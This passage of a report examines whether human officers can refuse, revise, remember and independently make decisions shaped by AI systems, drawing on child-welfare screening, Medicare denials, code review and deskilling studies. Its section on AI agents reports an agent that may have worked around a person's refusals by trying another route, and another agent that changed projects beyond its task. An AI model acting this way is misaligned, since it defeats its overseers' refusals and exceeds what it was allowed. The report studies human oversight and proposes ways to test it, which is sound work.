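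Workers often did not follow the incorrect scores. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30 percent of the others. Investigations suggested they had good reason, since the county accepted more than half of the reports scored too low for services, compared with 15 percent of the others. Workers also overrode flags, although screening out a flagged report required a supervisor's approval. They screened out 43 percent of the wrongly flagged reports, compared with 34 percent of all flagged reports.

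De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons workers could do this. They had heard the call and could still open the original records, which held the correct history even when the tool counted it as zero. They also had time to look, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived. The researchers could not test which reason mattered most. People hired later would lack the experience of working without a score.

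The study is good evidence that people did not follow the scores blindly, but it does not give a refusal rate, because nobody recorded what the workers privately thought. They acted on 86 percent of their disagreements if they wanted to screen out half of the wrongly flagged reports, but on only 54 percent if they wanted to screen out 80 percent. "Wrongly" here means only that the displayed score differed from the model's intended score, which could itself be wrong about the child.

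In the later paper, Fogliato and colleagues are more cautious about the flags. They found that the fault did not occur at random, so the affected reports may have differed in ways that workers would have noticed anyway. Their sample contained only 41 wrongly flagged reports, so a figure such as 57 percent could easily be 15 points too high or too low. They also compared wrongly flagged reports with similar unflagged ones, and saw a hint that the flag made workers more likely to screen a report in. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because workers may have discounted a false flag without ignoring it completely.

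The evidence that workers refused recommendations is strongest where refusing was easy. A worker who thought a score was too low could screen the report in without asking anyone. Screening out a flagged report required a supervisor's approval, and the evidence on those refusals is limited and mixed.

### Discretion on paper

Allegheny County has consistently said that its staff are free to disagree. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* quotes the county's assurance that supervisors have "full discretion over call screening decisions", and Allegheny County DHS (2024) said the same of call screeners.

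*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviewed ten documents on controversial American risk-assessment tools and found the same emphasis on human discretion in all of them.

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports that staff at the Allegheny hotline felt pressure not to override the tool's flags too often. The researchers spent about 37 hours there observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. Staff knew that an analytics team discussed their override rates at monthly meetings. Nobody had told them what rate was acceptable, but they felt that in some months they had exceeded an unspoken limit. Some said they sometimes went along with the tool against their own judgement, and one explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

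Staff who overrode a flag also had to write an explanation. The tool's designers wanted this to make people reflect, but staff found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. The replies they did get tended to explain why the score had been right. Staff believed they had become less likely to disagree with the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues' data end in December 2017, and staff may have become less willing to refuse after that. Thirteen people's accounts can't show how much staff's willingness weakened, or how often they gave in.

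One call screener said the score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched this person switch from screening a report out to screening it in after seeing a high score, saying "I have to recommend it". The score was not high enough to trigger the approval rule, but the screener felt bound by the rule anyway, which an office would have missed if it checked only its written rules.

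Caseworkers in Douglas County felt freer to disagree. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of their discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and rarely changed a decision to match a score. They argued that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and lacked context. Ignoring a middling score is not refusal, since such a score carries no particular recommendation. A tool can still be useful when staff are free to disagree with it. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment that randomised access to a child-protection tool, access reduced harm to children, although it did not lead workers to screen in high-scoring cases at a different rate from low-scoring ones.

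### Saying no to an AI agent

An AI agent might collect a claimant's records, draft the letter and schedule the payment, asking the officer for permission at some steps and not at others. The officer has no single recommendation to reject, so refusing means withholding permission or interrupting the agent while it works. Most of the evidence comes from software development, where people adopted AI agents early.

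In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, about 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them, and 21 percent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said "I'm not going to read anything" when describing a job due in three hours.

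About 62 percent of the same people said they would never give an AI agent access to sensitive data, and 56 percent would never give it full administrative control of a computer. About 77 percent said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. They seem to refuse only the requests that worry them most, but these are self-reports, and people may overstate how careful they are.

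Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission requests. That number is as ambiguous as a low override rate, because most of the requests may be harmless. They describe a more worrying experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an AI agent's actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the task. Letting people write rules in advance didn't help, perhaps because they set most of the rules to "ask" and so faced the same decisions later. It is unclear whether they failed to notice the overreach or noticed it and approved it anyway.

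An AI agent may get around even a clear refusal. One interviewee refused several requests from an agent that was fixing a bug. The agent eventually stopped asking and tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues therefore distinguish between denying an action and ruling out an approach. At the benefits office, an officer might deny an AI agent access to a claimant's psychiatric notes, and the agent might then infer the same diagnosis from pharmacy records. This is useful if the officer objected only to opening that file, but it defeats the refusal if the officer wanted to keep the diagnosis out of the decision. An office can test for this by denying a request and checking whether the agent obtains the same information another way.

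Sometimes the person never gets a chance to refuse. Another interviewee gave an AI agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others too. It already had permission for everything it did, so no approval request appeared.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures what people did rather than what they reported. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, but users can let it approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions did this in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and those with around 750 did it in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work, from start to stop), compared with 5 percent for new users.

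Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It advises against rules that would make people approve every action. This conclusion suits a company that sells AI agents, but the evidence on approvals gives it some support. People who click "yes" out of habit aren't refusing much, and they may use their attention better elsewhere. The programmer Simon Willison likewise argues that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely. But he also points out that letting software decide which actions to allow would still have failed to prevent the action in 11 percent of cases.

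The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of active oversight than it looks, since many interruptions aren't refusals. Across all users, people interrupted to supply missing context or corrections 32 percent of the time, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much 17 percent of the time. Others interrupted because they already had what they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they step in with context or corrections in only about 3 percent of turns.

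Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, on which more goes wrong. Interruptions would then rise even if people were no better at noticing problems and no more willing to act on them. We also can't tell from the averages whether the people who approve everything are the ones who interrupt. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69 percent said they interrupt, redirect or stop AI agents, but 40 percent said they let them run with little monitoring. Some gave both answers, so the same person may watch one task closely and ignore the next. The interruption rate within automatically approved sessions would be more informative than either average.

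Whether the shift is a loss also depends on what the AI agent is doing. A person who interrupts an agent, instead of approving each action in advance, can stop only what hasn't happened yet. That is often enough in programming, where people can test the result and undo a bad change. In a separate sample of AI agents' actions, Anthropic judged only 0.8 percent to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A benefits office has fewer ways to test whether a decision is right, and a claimant who misses a rent payment may not recover even if the money arrives later.

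An officer who lets an AI agent gather records freely but must approve every denial letter gives up little control, and may have more time to read the letters. If the agent also sends the letters automatically, the officer cannot refuse unless they see each letter in time to stop it. The office can measure the officer's ability to refuse by planting unwanted actions in test cases and recording which ones the officer recognises as wrong. The refusal rate is the share of those recognised actions that the officer stops before they take effect.

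## Can a decision be revised after the AI has shaped it?

Once a denial letter has gone out, the officer can no longer refuse the AI system's recommendation and can only reopen the claim and correct the decision. People also revise earlier, when they change their minds while reading a file or edit the AI system's draft. An office should measure changes of mind, edits and reversals separately, because an officer who improves every draft letter may never reopen a closed claim.

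### Changes of mind and edits

An office can measure changes of mind by asking officers for a provisional answer and logging what they look at before they give a final one. Suppose officers change their answers on 50 of 1,000 claims. On 30 of these, the officer had just opened a document they hadn't read, such as a payslip. On the other 20, the only new thing on the screen was the AI system's recommendation. New evidence prompted 60 percent of the changes, and the recommendation alone prompted 40 percent. The distinction matters because an AI agent can persuade people to adopt a position it was assigned at random, as in the coin-flip trial.

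A change that follows only the AI system's view may be correct, since the system may have pointed out a rule the officer had overlooked. The office can include some claims with known answers and check whether such changes make decisions more accurate. It should also count the claims where the officer kept their answer after decisive evidence against it turned up.

When officers edit drafts, the office needs to know how many drafts they change and what the changes do. The amount of text changed is a poor guide, because adding the word "not" to a letter can reverse a finding but changes fewer characters than reformatting the address. Suppose officers edit 400 of 1,000 draft letters, but 380 of the edits affect only the wording. Officers have then edited 40 percent of the letters but changed the facts, reasons or outcome in only 2 percent. Even 2 percent may be enough if the drafts are good,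 so to find out whether officers catch mistakes, the office would have to plant factual errors in some drafts and count how many of the errors are removed.

There is little evidence on how people edit what AI systems write. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 67 percent of software developers reported that they edit, add to, leave out, verify or discuss review comments written by AI. This figure is self-reported and combines rewriting with checking, so it doesn't show how often developers changed anything important.

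### Reopening a closed claim

The reopening rate is the share of closed claims that officers reopen after decisive new evidence arrives. Suppose such evidence arrives for 40 wrongly denied claims, and officers reopen 30 and correct 24. The reopening rate is 75 percent, but only 60 percent of the claimants get the right decision. The office should also record the time to correction, from the day the evidence arrives to the day the new decision takes effect. An average over the 24 corrected claims would leave out the 16 that remain uncorrected. Reporting how many of the 40 the office corrected within a set period, such as 14 days, is more informative.

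Correcting one claim may not be enough, because software can repeat the same mistake on many others. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, describes an insurer whose system failed to send certain bills for manual review. The insurer discovered this only after investigators asked for the file on a $108 physical therapy bill. It then reported that the same error might have affected 163 other payment requests. When an officer finds that the AI system missed a scanned letter, the office should record whether anybody looked for other claims with the same problem.

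### Why reversals on appeal are hard to interpret

Many organisations have no such records and point to appeals instead. Suppose an office denies 1,000 claims, claimants appeal 100 of the denials, and the office reverses 80. Nobody has reviewed the other 900 denials, so the 80 percent reversal rate doesn't show that most denials are wrong or that the office corrects its mistakes.

If all 900 were right, the office wrongly denied 80 claims, or 8 percent. If all 900 were wrong, it wrongly denied 980, or 98 percent. In general,

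share wrongly denied = (0.1 × 0.8) + (0.9 × w)

where w is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. The appeals themselves reveal little about w. People with strong claims may be more likely to appeal, which would make w lower than 80 percent. But some people with strong claims are too ill to fill in the forms.

This calculation also assumes that the office decided every appeal correctly and that every reversal corrected a mistake. But a claimant may have supplied a missing document only on appeal, so the officer may have been right to deny the claim on the original file. The office may also have reversed a denial because fighting the appeal would have cost more than paying the claim. In either case, the true share could be below 8 percent.

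The office could estimate how many denials were wrong by giving a random sample of 100 of the 900 unappealed files to experienced officers who see neither the AI system's recommendation nor the original decision. If they find 10 wrong denials, the best estimate is that 90 of the 900 were wrong. Adding the 80 reversals gives 170 wrong denials in 1,000, or 17 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 13 to 24 percent. Appeals would then have corrected 80 of about 170 wrong denials, or 47 percent, which is a much better measure of the office's capacity to revise its decisions than the 80 percent reversal rate.

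### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

The same problem arises on a large scale in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. These plans often require prior authorisation, which means the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 percent of the denials that were appealed. Because most denials were not appealed, these figures alone cannot narrow the share of all denials that were wrong beyond a range of 9 to 98 percent.

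Newer figures don't narrow the range. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest insurers overturned 67 percent of appealed denials in 2025. The rate may not really have fallen from earlier years, because the 2025 figure covers fewer insurers and leaves out urgent requests. Insurers also don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so one that reports overturning 0 percent may have rejected every appeal or received none.

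In a review that is now old, the HHS Office of Inspector General randomly sampled 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts checked the eligible cases, and physicians examined some of the medical records. The office estimated that 13 percent of the denials met Medicare's coverage rules, so traditional Medicare would probably have approved the care. In the same year, insurers overturned more than 80 percent of the denials that patients appealed. Using that reversal rate as the error rate for all denials would have overestimated the errors about sixfold.

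Within three months, the insurers had approved only about 3 of every 13 requests in the sample that they had wrongly denied even though the requests met the rules. They had reversed every one of these denials that somebody appealed, but most of the affected patients hadn't appealed.

Some people would dispute that all of the 13 percent were wrong. Some insurers had applied their own criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan, and the government's guidance was unclear about whether they could. Since 2024, federal rules have required the plans to follow traditional Medicare's criteria, so the share may have changed.

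Reversal rates are highest for skilled nursing facilities, which care for people recovering after a hospital stay. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a review of 19 insurers in June 2024, found that patients and their doctors appealed 18 percent of denials of this care and that insurers overturned 95 percent of those. The office concluded that insurers had initially denied some people care they needed, and expressed concern about the denials that nobody appealed. If every overturned denial was wrong, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 17 percent, if none of the unappealed ones were, to 99 percent, if all of them were.

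Insurers may have reversed some of them for reasons other than error. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) explains that if an insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's quality rating. Giving in early may therefore be safer. The industry considers the data outdated. An advocacy group for the plans told MedCity News (2026) that insurers have since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorisations across their markets. None of these figures separates the denials that an AI system influenced from the rest.

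### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Half of the nursing-facility requests in the 2024 review went through naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, and insurers overturned 97 percent of its denials on appeal. NaviHealth also built nH Predict, a tool that predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with about six million others. The 97 percent figure is an official finding about requests for admission and doesn't establish whether nH Predict caused any wrongful denials. Two patients' families filed a lawsuit over that question in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023.

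The families allege that UnitedHealth and naviHealth used nH Predict to deny care in breach of patients' insurance agreements. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, traces the widely repeated claim that the tool has a 90 percent error rate to their complaint. The complaint alleges that patients won about 90 percent of appeals, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. The 90 percent is therefore a reversal rate for appealed denials, and if both numbers are right, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anything from 0.2 percent to almost 100 percent.

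Potter also describes internal naviHealth documents, first reported by the news site STAT, that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the predicted length. Staff who missed it risked discipline. A target like that would leave staff little room to revise a prediction when a patient recovered slowly. UnitedHealth rejects the allegations. It maintains that the tool only helps providers and families anticipate what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan, Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

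No court has decided who is right. In February 2025 the judge allowed some of the claims to proceed. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce a wide range of documents. Its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) still called the case a "putative" class action, meaning the families did not yet have permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then gave them until 14 September to submit expert evidence on whether they should get that permission. In August, according to *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence.

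### Software, where reversing is cheap

Software developers can reverse a decision much more easily than a patient can win an appeal. Their tools keep earlier versions of the code, so a developer can often undo a change in minutes, and the log records the reversal.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes), within a year.

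| | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output slightly more than doubled, and the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. They don't claim that quality held up in every respect, because a revert rate leaves many aspects of quality unmeasured.

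A developer reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem. A slightly wrong calculation may go unnoticed for months, and code that works but is hard to maintain may never prompt a revert. Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. A growing number of changes can hide faults too. He and colleagues estimated that, at the usage levels of April 2026, AI use multiplied each developer's reverts by 1.4 and their pull requests by 1.8, so the share of reverts fell even though their number rose.

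People were also checking a smaller share of the changes, because the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also found a decline in review comments in code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of their early 2024 level on changes made with AI, and to 46 percent on other changes.

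AI reviewers may have caught many of the faults that people used to find. But a steady revert rate could also mean that more faults went unnoticed, just as a denial stands when nobody appeals. The company could check by having experienced developers examine a random sample of the changes that nobody reverted.

### When undoing comes too late

Sometimes a person can reverse a decision but not its effects. Reverting code doesn't retrieve an email that the code has already sent. If an officer clicks "undo" after a payment has gone to the wrong account, the office's record changes but the money stays where it is.

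In health care, even a successful appeal can come too late to prevent harm. The HHS Office of Inspector General describes a woman with endometrial cancer whose insurer took five weeks to approve a scan that her doctors needed to plan treatment. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation after Gene Lokken, the 91-year-old man whose estate leads the nH Predict lawsuit, broke his leg and ankle. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. A court could order UnitedHealth to repay them, but it could not restore care that a poorer patient had gone without.

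An office should therefore compare its time to correction with the time claimants have before the harm becomes permanent. The office in the earlier example eventually corrected 24 of its 40 wrongful denials, or 60 percent. If only 10 of those corrections arrived before the rent was due, the office protected 25 percent of the wrongly denied claimants from missing a payment.

AI agents can leave only seconds to revise a decision, because they can make it and carry it out in the same run. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of AI agents' actions are irreversible, but an agent may take many actions on each claim. If an agent took 200 actions on a claim, an average of 1.6 would be irreversible at that rate, and sending the denial letter could easily be one of them.

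## Does the person remember what was decided, and keep the skill to decide alone?

An officer who discovers that the AI system missed a scanned letter may want to correct other claims with the same fault, but first has to remember or find out which claims looked similar. When a claimant appeals, an officer who can't recall why they denied the claim can't defend the denial or learn from it. If they mistake the AI system's reason for their own, they may never think to question the system.

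An office can test four things separately. Six months after the officer denied the warehouse worker's back-injury claim, a reviewer can ask what the officer decided. The reviewer can then ask for the reasons and compare them with a note from the day of the decision. To test source memory, which is memory of where an idea came from, the reviewer can ask whether the officer or the AI system first pointed out that the medical evidence stopped in March. Finally, the office can switch the system off and give the officer a similar new claim. The results may differ, since an officer might remember the denial and the gap in the evidence perfectly, yet wrongly believe they spotted the gap themselves.

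Nobody remembers 1,000 claims in detail, with or without AI, so the useful comparison is between claims the officer decided with the AI system and similar claims they decided alone.

### Remembering the content

In the best-known experiment on recall, from *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), 54 people wrote essays in 20 minutes. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third had no tools. Shortly afterwards, the researchers asked everyone to quote a sentence from their own essay without looking.

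After the first essay, none of the 18 ChatGPT users quoted a sentence correctly, compared with 15 of the 18 search-engine users and 16 of the 18 people without tools. That gap is far too large to be chance, even in such small groups. But it shrank once participants knew the question was coming. After the second essay 14 of the ChatGPT users quoted correctly, and after the third 12 did, compared with 16 in each of the other groups. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT users could evidently remember sentences when they had a reason to. If an office wants to know what officers normally remember, it should therefore not announce its recall tests, although announcing them might be an easy way to make officers pay more attention.

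Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that the study by Kosmyna and colleagues needed about 159 participants for its main comparisons. They also doubt that quoting a sentence is a good test of memory, since understanding the argument seems more important and ChatGPT's sentences may be harder to memorise. Kosmyna and colleagues asked participants to summarise their main points, which would have been a better test, but did not report the results. In a fourth session, 18 participants swapped between ChatGPT and no tools. The paper's results and discussion sections are inconsistent about which group then quoted better, so we can't draw conclusions about recall from that session.

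Some press coverage claimed much more than the data supported. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) asked journalists not to write that AI makes people "dumb" or causes "brain damage".

The quoting test took place minutes after the writing, but an appeal may come months after a denial. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) describes a randomised study by Barcaui in which students studied either with unrestricted access to ChatGPT or by traditional methods. On a test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group scored lower. That delay is closer to the time between a denial and an appeal, but students are trying to retain what they study, while an officer is mostly trying to finish the claim.

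### Remembering whose idea it was

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested source memory in *The AI Memory Gap*. They gave 184 adults eight practical problems, such as reducing plastic waste in the ocean. For each problem, participants listed five ideas in a few keywords, then wrote a sentence about each idea. They had to use a chatbot's output for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, and they did the rest alone. About a week later, they saw the 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones, and had to identify the source of each idea and each sentence. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the follow-up would test their memory.

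| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Recognised having worked on it | Correct about the idea's source | Correct about the sentence's source | Confidence about the idea's source (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 98% | 92% | 92% | 85 |
| AI | Participant | 97% | 38% | 79% | 80 |
| Participant | AI | 95% | 64% | 80% | 80 |
| AI | AI | 88% | 79% | 89% | 79 |

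People were worst at identifying the source of an idea when the AI supplied it and they wrote it up. They were right only 38 percent of the time, which is worse than chance, and usually claimed the AI's idea as their own. An officer is in much the same position when the AI system supplies the grounds for a denial and the officer writes the letter.

Part of this may be reasonable guessing that went wrong. In the follow-up, participants saw the sentence but not the original keywords, and 58 percent mentioned using the writing style as a clue. Someone who recognises their own phrasing will tend to assume that the idea was theirs too. That guess is right when they did everything themselves and wrong when the AI supplied the idea, which fits the pattern in the table. Zindulka and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing, and estimated that people remembered the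 source of only 39 percent of the ideas they recognised. Officers who reread their own letters could also mistake the AI's ideas for their own.

Asking people how sure they are doesn't help much. For AI ideas they had written up themselves, participants were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

Participants also said they remembered 39 percent of the unseen sentences about a problem they had worked on. Benefit claims resemble one another at least as closely as those sentences did, so a recall test should include some claims that the officer never handled. Otherwise an officer who claims to remember every case would get a perfect score.

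The experiment probably overstates the problem in one respect, because participants produced 40 ideas in about 75 minutes and nothing depended on those ideas. Officers also know that the AI system contributed to every claim, but they may forget which reasons it contributed. Remembering a decision accurately doesn't prevent this. In the coin-flip trial, analysts mostly remembered what they had decided but still gave the agent's arguments as their own reasons.

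### Remembering the reasons

People can give convincing reasons for a decision without remembering why they made it, or even when they didn't make it. In 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. In 3 of the 15 trials, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants failed to notice 87 percent of the swaps at the time. Some explained their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

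Psychologists call this choice blindness. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that earlier comparisons found no significant difference between the reasons people gave for real choices and for swapped ones, on measures such as certainty, emotion and detail. A reviewer who judges an officer's memory by how specific and confident the explanation sounds could be badly wrong.

*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* argues that poor memory alone doesn't produce choice blindness, and notes that other researchers have replicated it with consumer preferences, moral decisions and people's reports of their own symptoms. The 87 percent figure may also overstate how often people failed to notice a swap. The share of undetected swaps had fallen to 70 percent by the end of the original experiment, and *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence,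 partly from changes in pupil size, that people detect some swaps without reporting them. A few participants in 2005 described features of the face they had really chosen while holding the other one, so they apparently remembered something about their original reasons.

Denying someone's income matters far more than choosing between two strangers' faces, and an officer would probably notice more often if a reviewer reversed the decision on a claim the officer had struggled with. Routine claims are a bigger concern. The office can ask for the officer's reasons before showing them the file, because an officer who has seen the outcome can invent a reason that fits it. The reviewer then compares the answer with what the officer wrote on the day of the decision. Even a perfect match shows only that the officer remembers the stated reason, which may have come from the AI system.

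### Working without the AI

An officer quickly forgets individual claims but can keep the skill of deciding them for decades. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77 percent of US physicians and 70 percent of nurses worried that they would lose their skills by relying too much on AI. The most discussed evidence of such skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

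Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced an AI system with those done without AI in the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of these procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

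That doesn't establish that the AI system caused the drop. *Brainrot* (2026) mentions that the centres randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without AI, but they could only do this once the system had arrived, so randomisation can't make the earlier patients comparable with the later ones. Other changes in those six months, such as in the season, the workload or the reasons patients came in, could have lowered the rate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises published objections that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy also didn't fall significantly.

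The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline. They told The Hospitalist that it appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, and that it was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. That last point is weaker support than it seems, because a centre with an unusually high detection rate over three months will tend to have a lower one in the next three, whether or not it buys new equipment.

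A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, June 2026). The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
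|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. Six of the 13 doctors had got worse, five had got better and two had stayed the same. The results don't rule out a modest loss, since the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. Those doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, which could have hidden a loss.

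Both studies may be right. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both, and the other Norwegian researchers point out that the Polish doctors did some procedures without AI while still using it in others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The Polish doctors may have grown used to waiting for the marker on the screen, a habit that could fade once the marker is permanently removed. If so, the Polish results are a better guide to what would happen in a benefits office on a day when its system crashes, and the Norwegian results are a better guide to what would happen if the office stopped using the system.

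Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and others in which unassisted detection did not decline after AI was introduced. A more convincing experiment would randomly give some doctors AI for months and then test everyone without it, but nobody seems to have done this. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* reviewed randomised trials and found that none tested doctors in a later period without AI.

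Experiments of that kind do exist for simpler tasks and much shorter periods. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had two groups solve about a dozen fraction problems, one with an AI assistant and one without, then removed the assistant without warning. The group that had used the assistant solved 57 percent of the last three problems, and the other group solved 74 percent. The way the researchers excluded weak participants may have inflated that gap, so they fixed the problem and repeated the experiment with 585 people. The gap shrank to 71 versus 77 percent.

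Fifteen minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to have erased anyone's knowledge of fractions. The group without AI had just had more practice, and the other group may have lost patience, since there was no penalty for wrong answers. People who mainly asked the assistant for answers scored lowest afterwards, at 65 percent. Those who asked for hints scored 76 percent, about the same as people who had no assistant. But people chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison doesn't show that asking for hints protects a skill.

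Some skills may not be worth keeping. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, Chehade says, "they don't need to open the belly", because the newer techniques can handle many of those complications. A benefits office could let its officers forget how to calculate payments by hand if a reliable program does it. The argument is weaker for judging claims as long as the office relies on its officers to catch the AI system's mistakes, because they use that skill to check each recommendation.

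An office should start testing unaided work before it introduces the AI system, because results with the system are a poor guide to how well people work without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people scored higher on logic puzzles with AI than they later did without it. The office also needs a comparison group, which the Polish study lacked. Suppose officers working alone decide 90 percent of test claims correctly beforehand and 84 percent a year later. If a team without the system fell from 90 to 87 percent over the same year, perhaps because the rules became more complicated, only 3 of the 6 points lost are likely to be due to the AI. That conclusion would be more reliable if the office chose at random which team got the system first.

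### Records as a substitute for memory

Doctors and judges rely on notes, and an officer can too. A record makes up for a poor memory if somebody can use it to reconstruct the decision, so it has to contain more than the recommendation and the outcome. For the back-injury claim, the log would need five things.

| What the log keeps | What a reviewer can find out from it |
|---|---|
| The input: every document in the file at the time | Whether the specialist's letter from May had arrived |
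| The output as the officer saw it, including the summary | Whether the summary mentioned the letter |
| The officer's own view before the recommendation appeared | Whether the officer had already noticed the gap after March |
| Any change the officer made, to the outcome or the letter | What the officer contributed after seeing the recommendation |
| The officer's reason, written at the time | Whether the reason they give at an appeal is the one they gave then |

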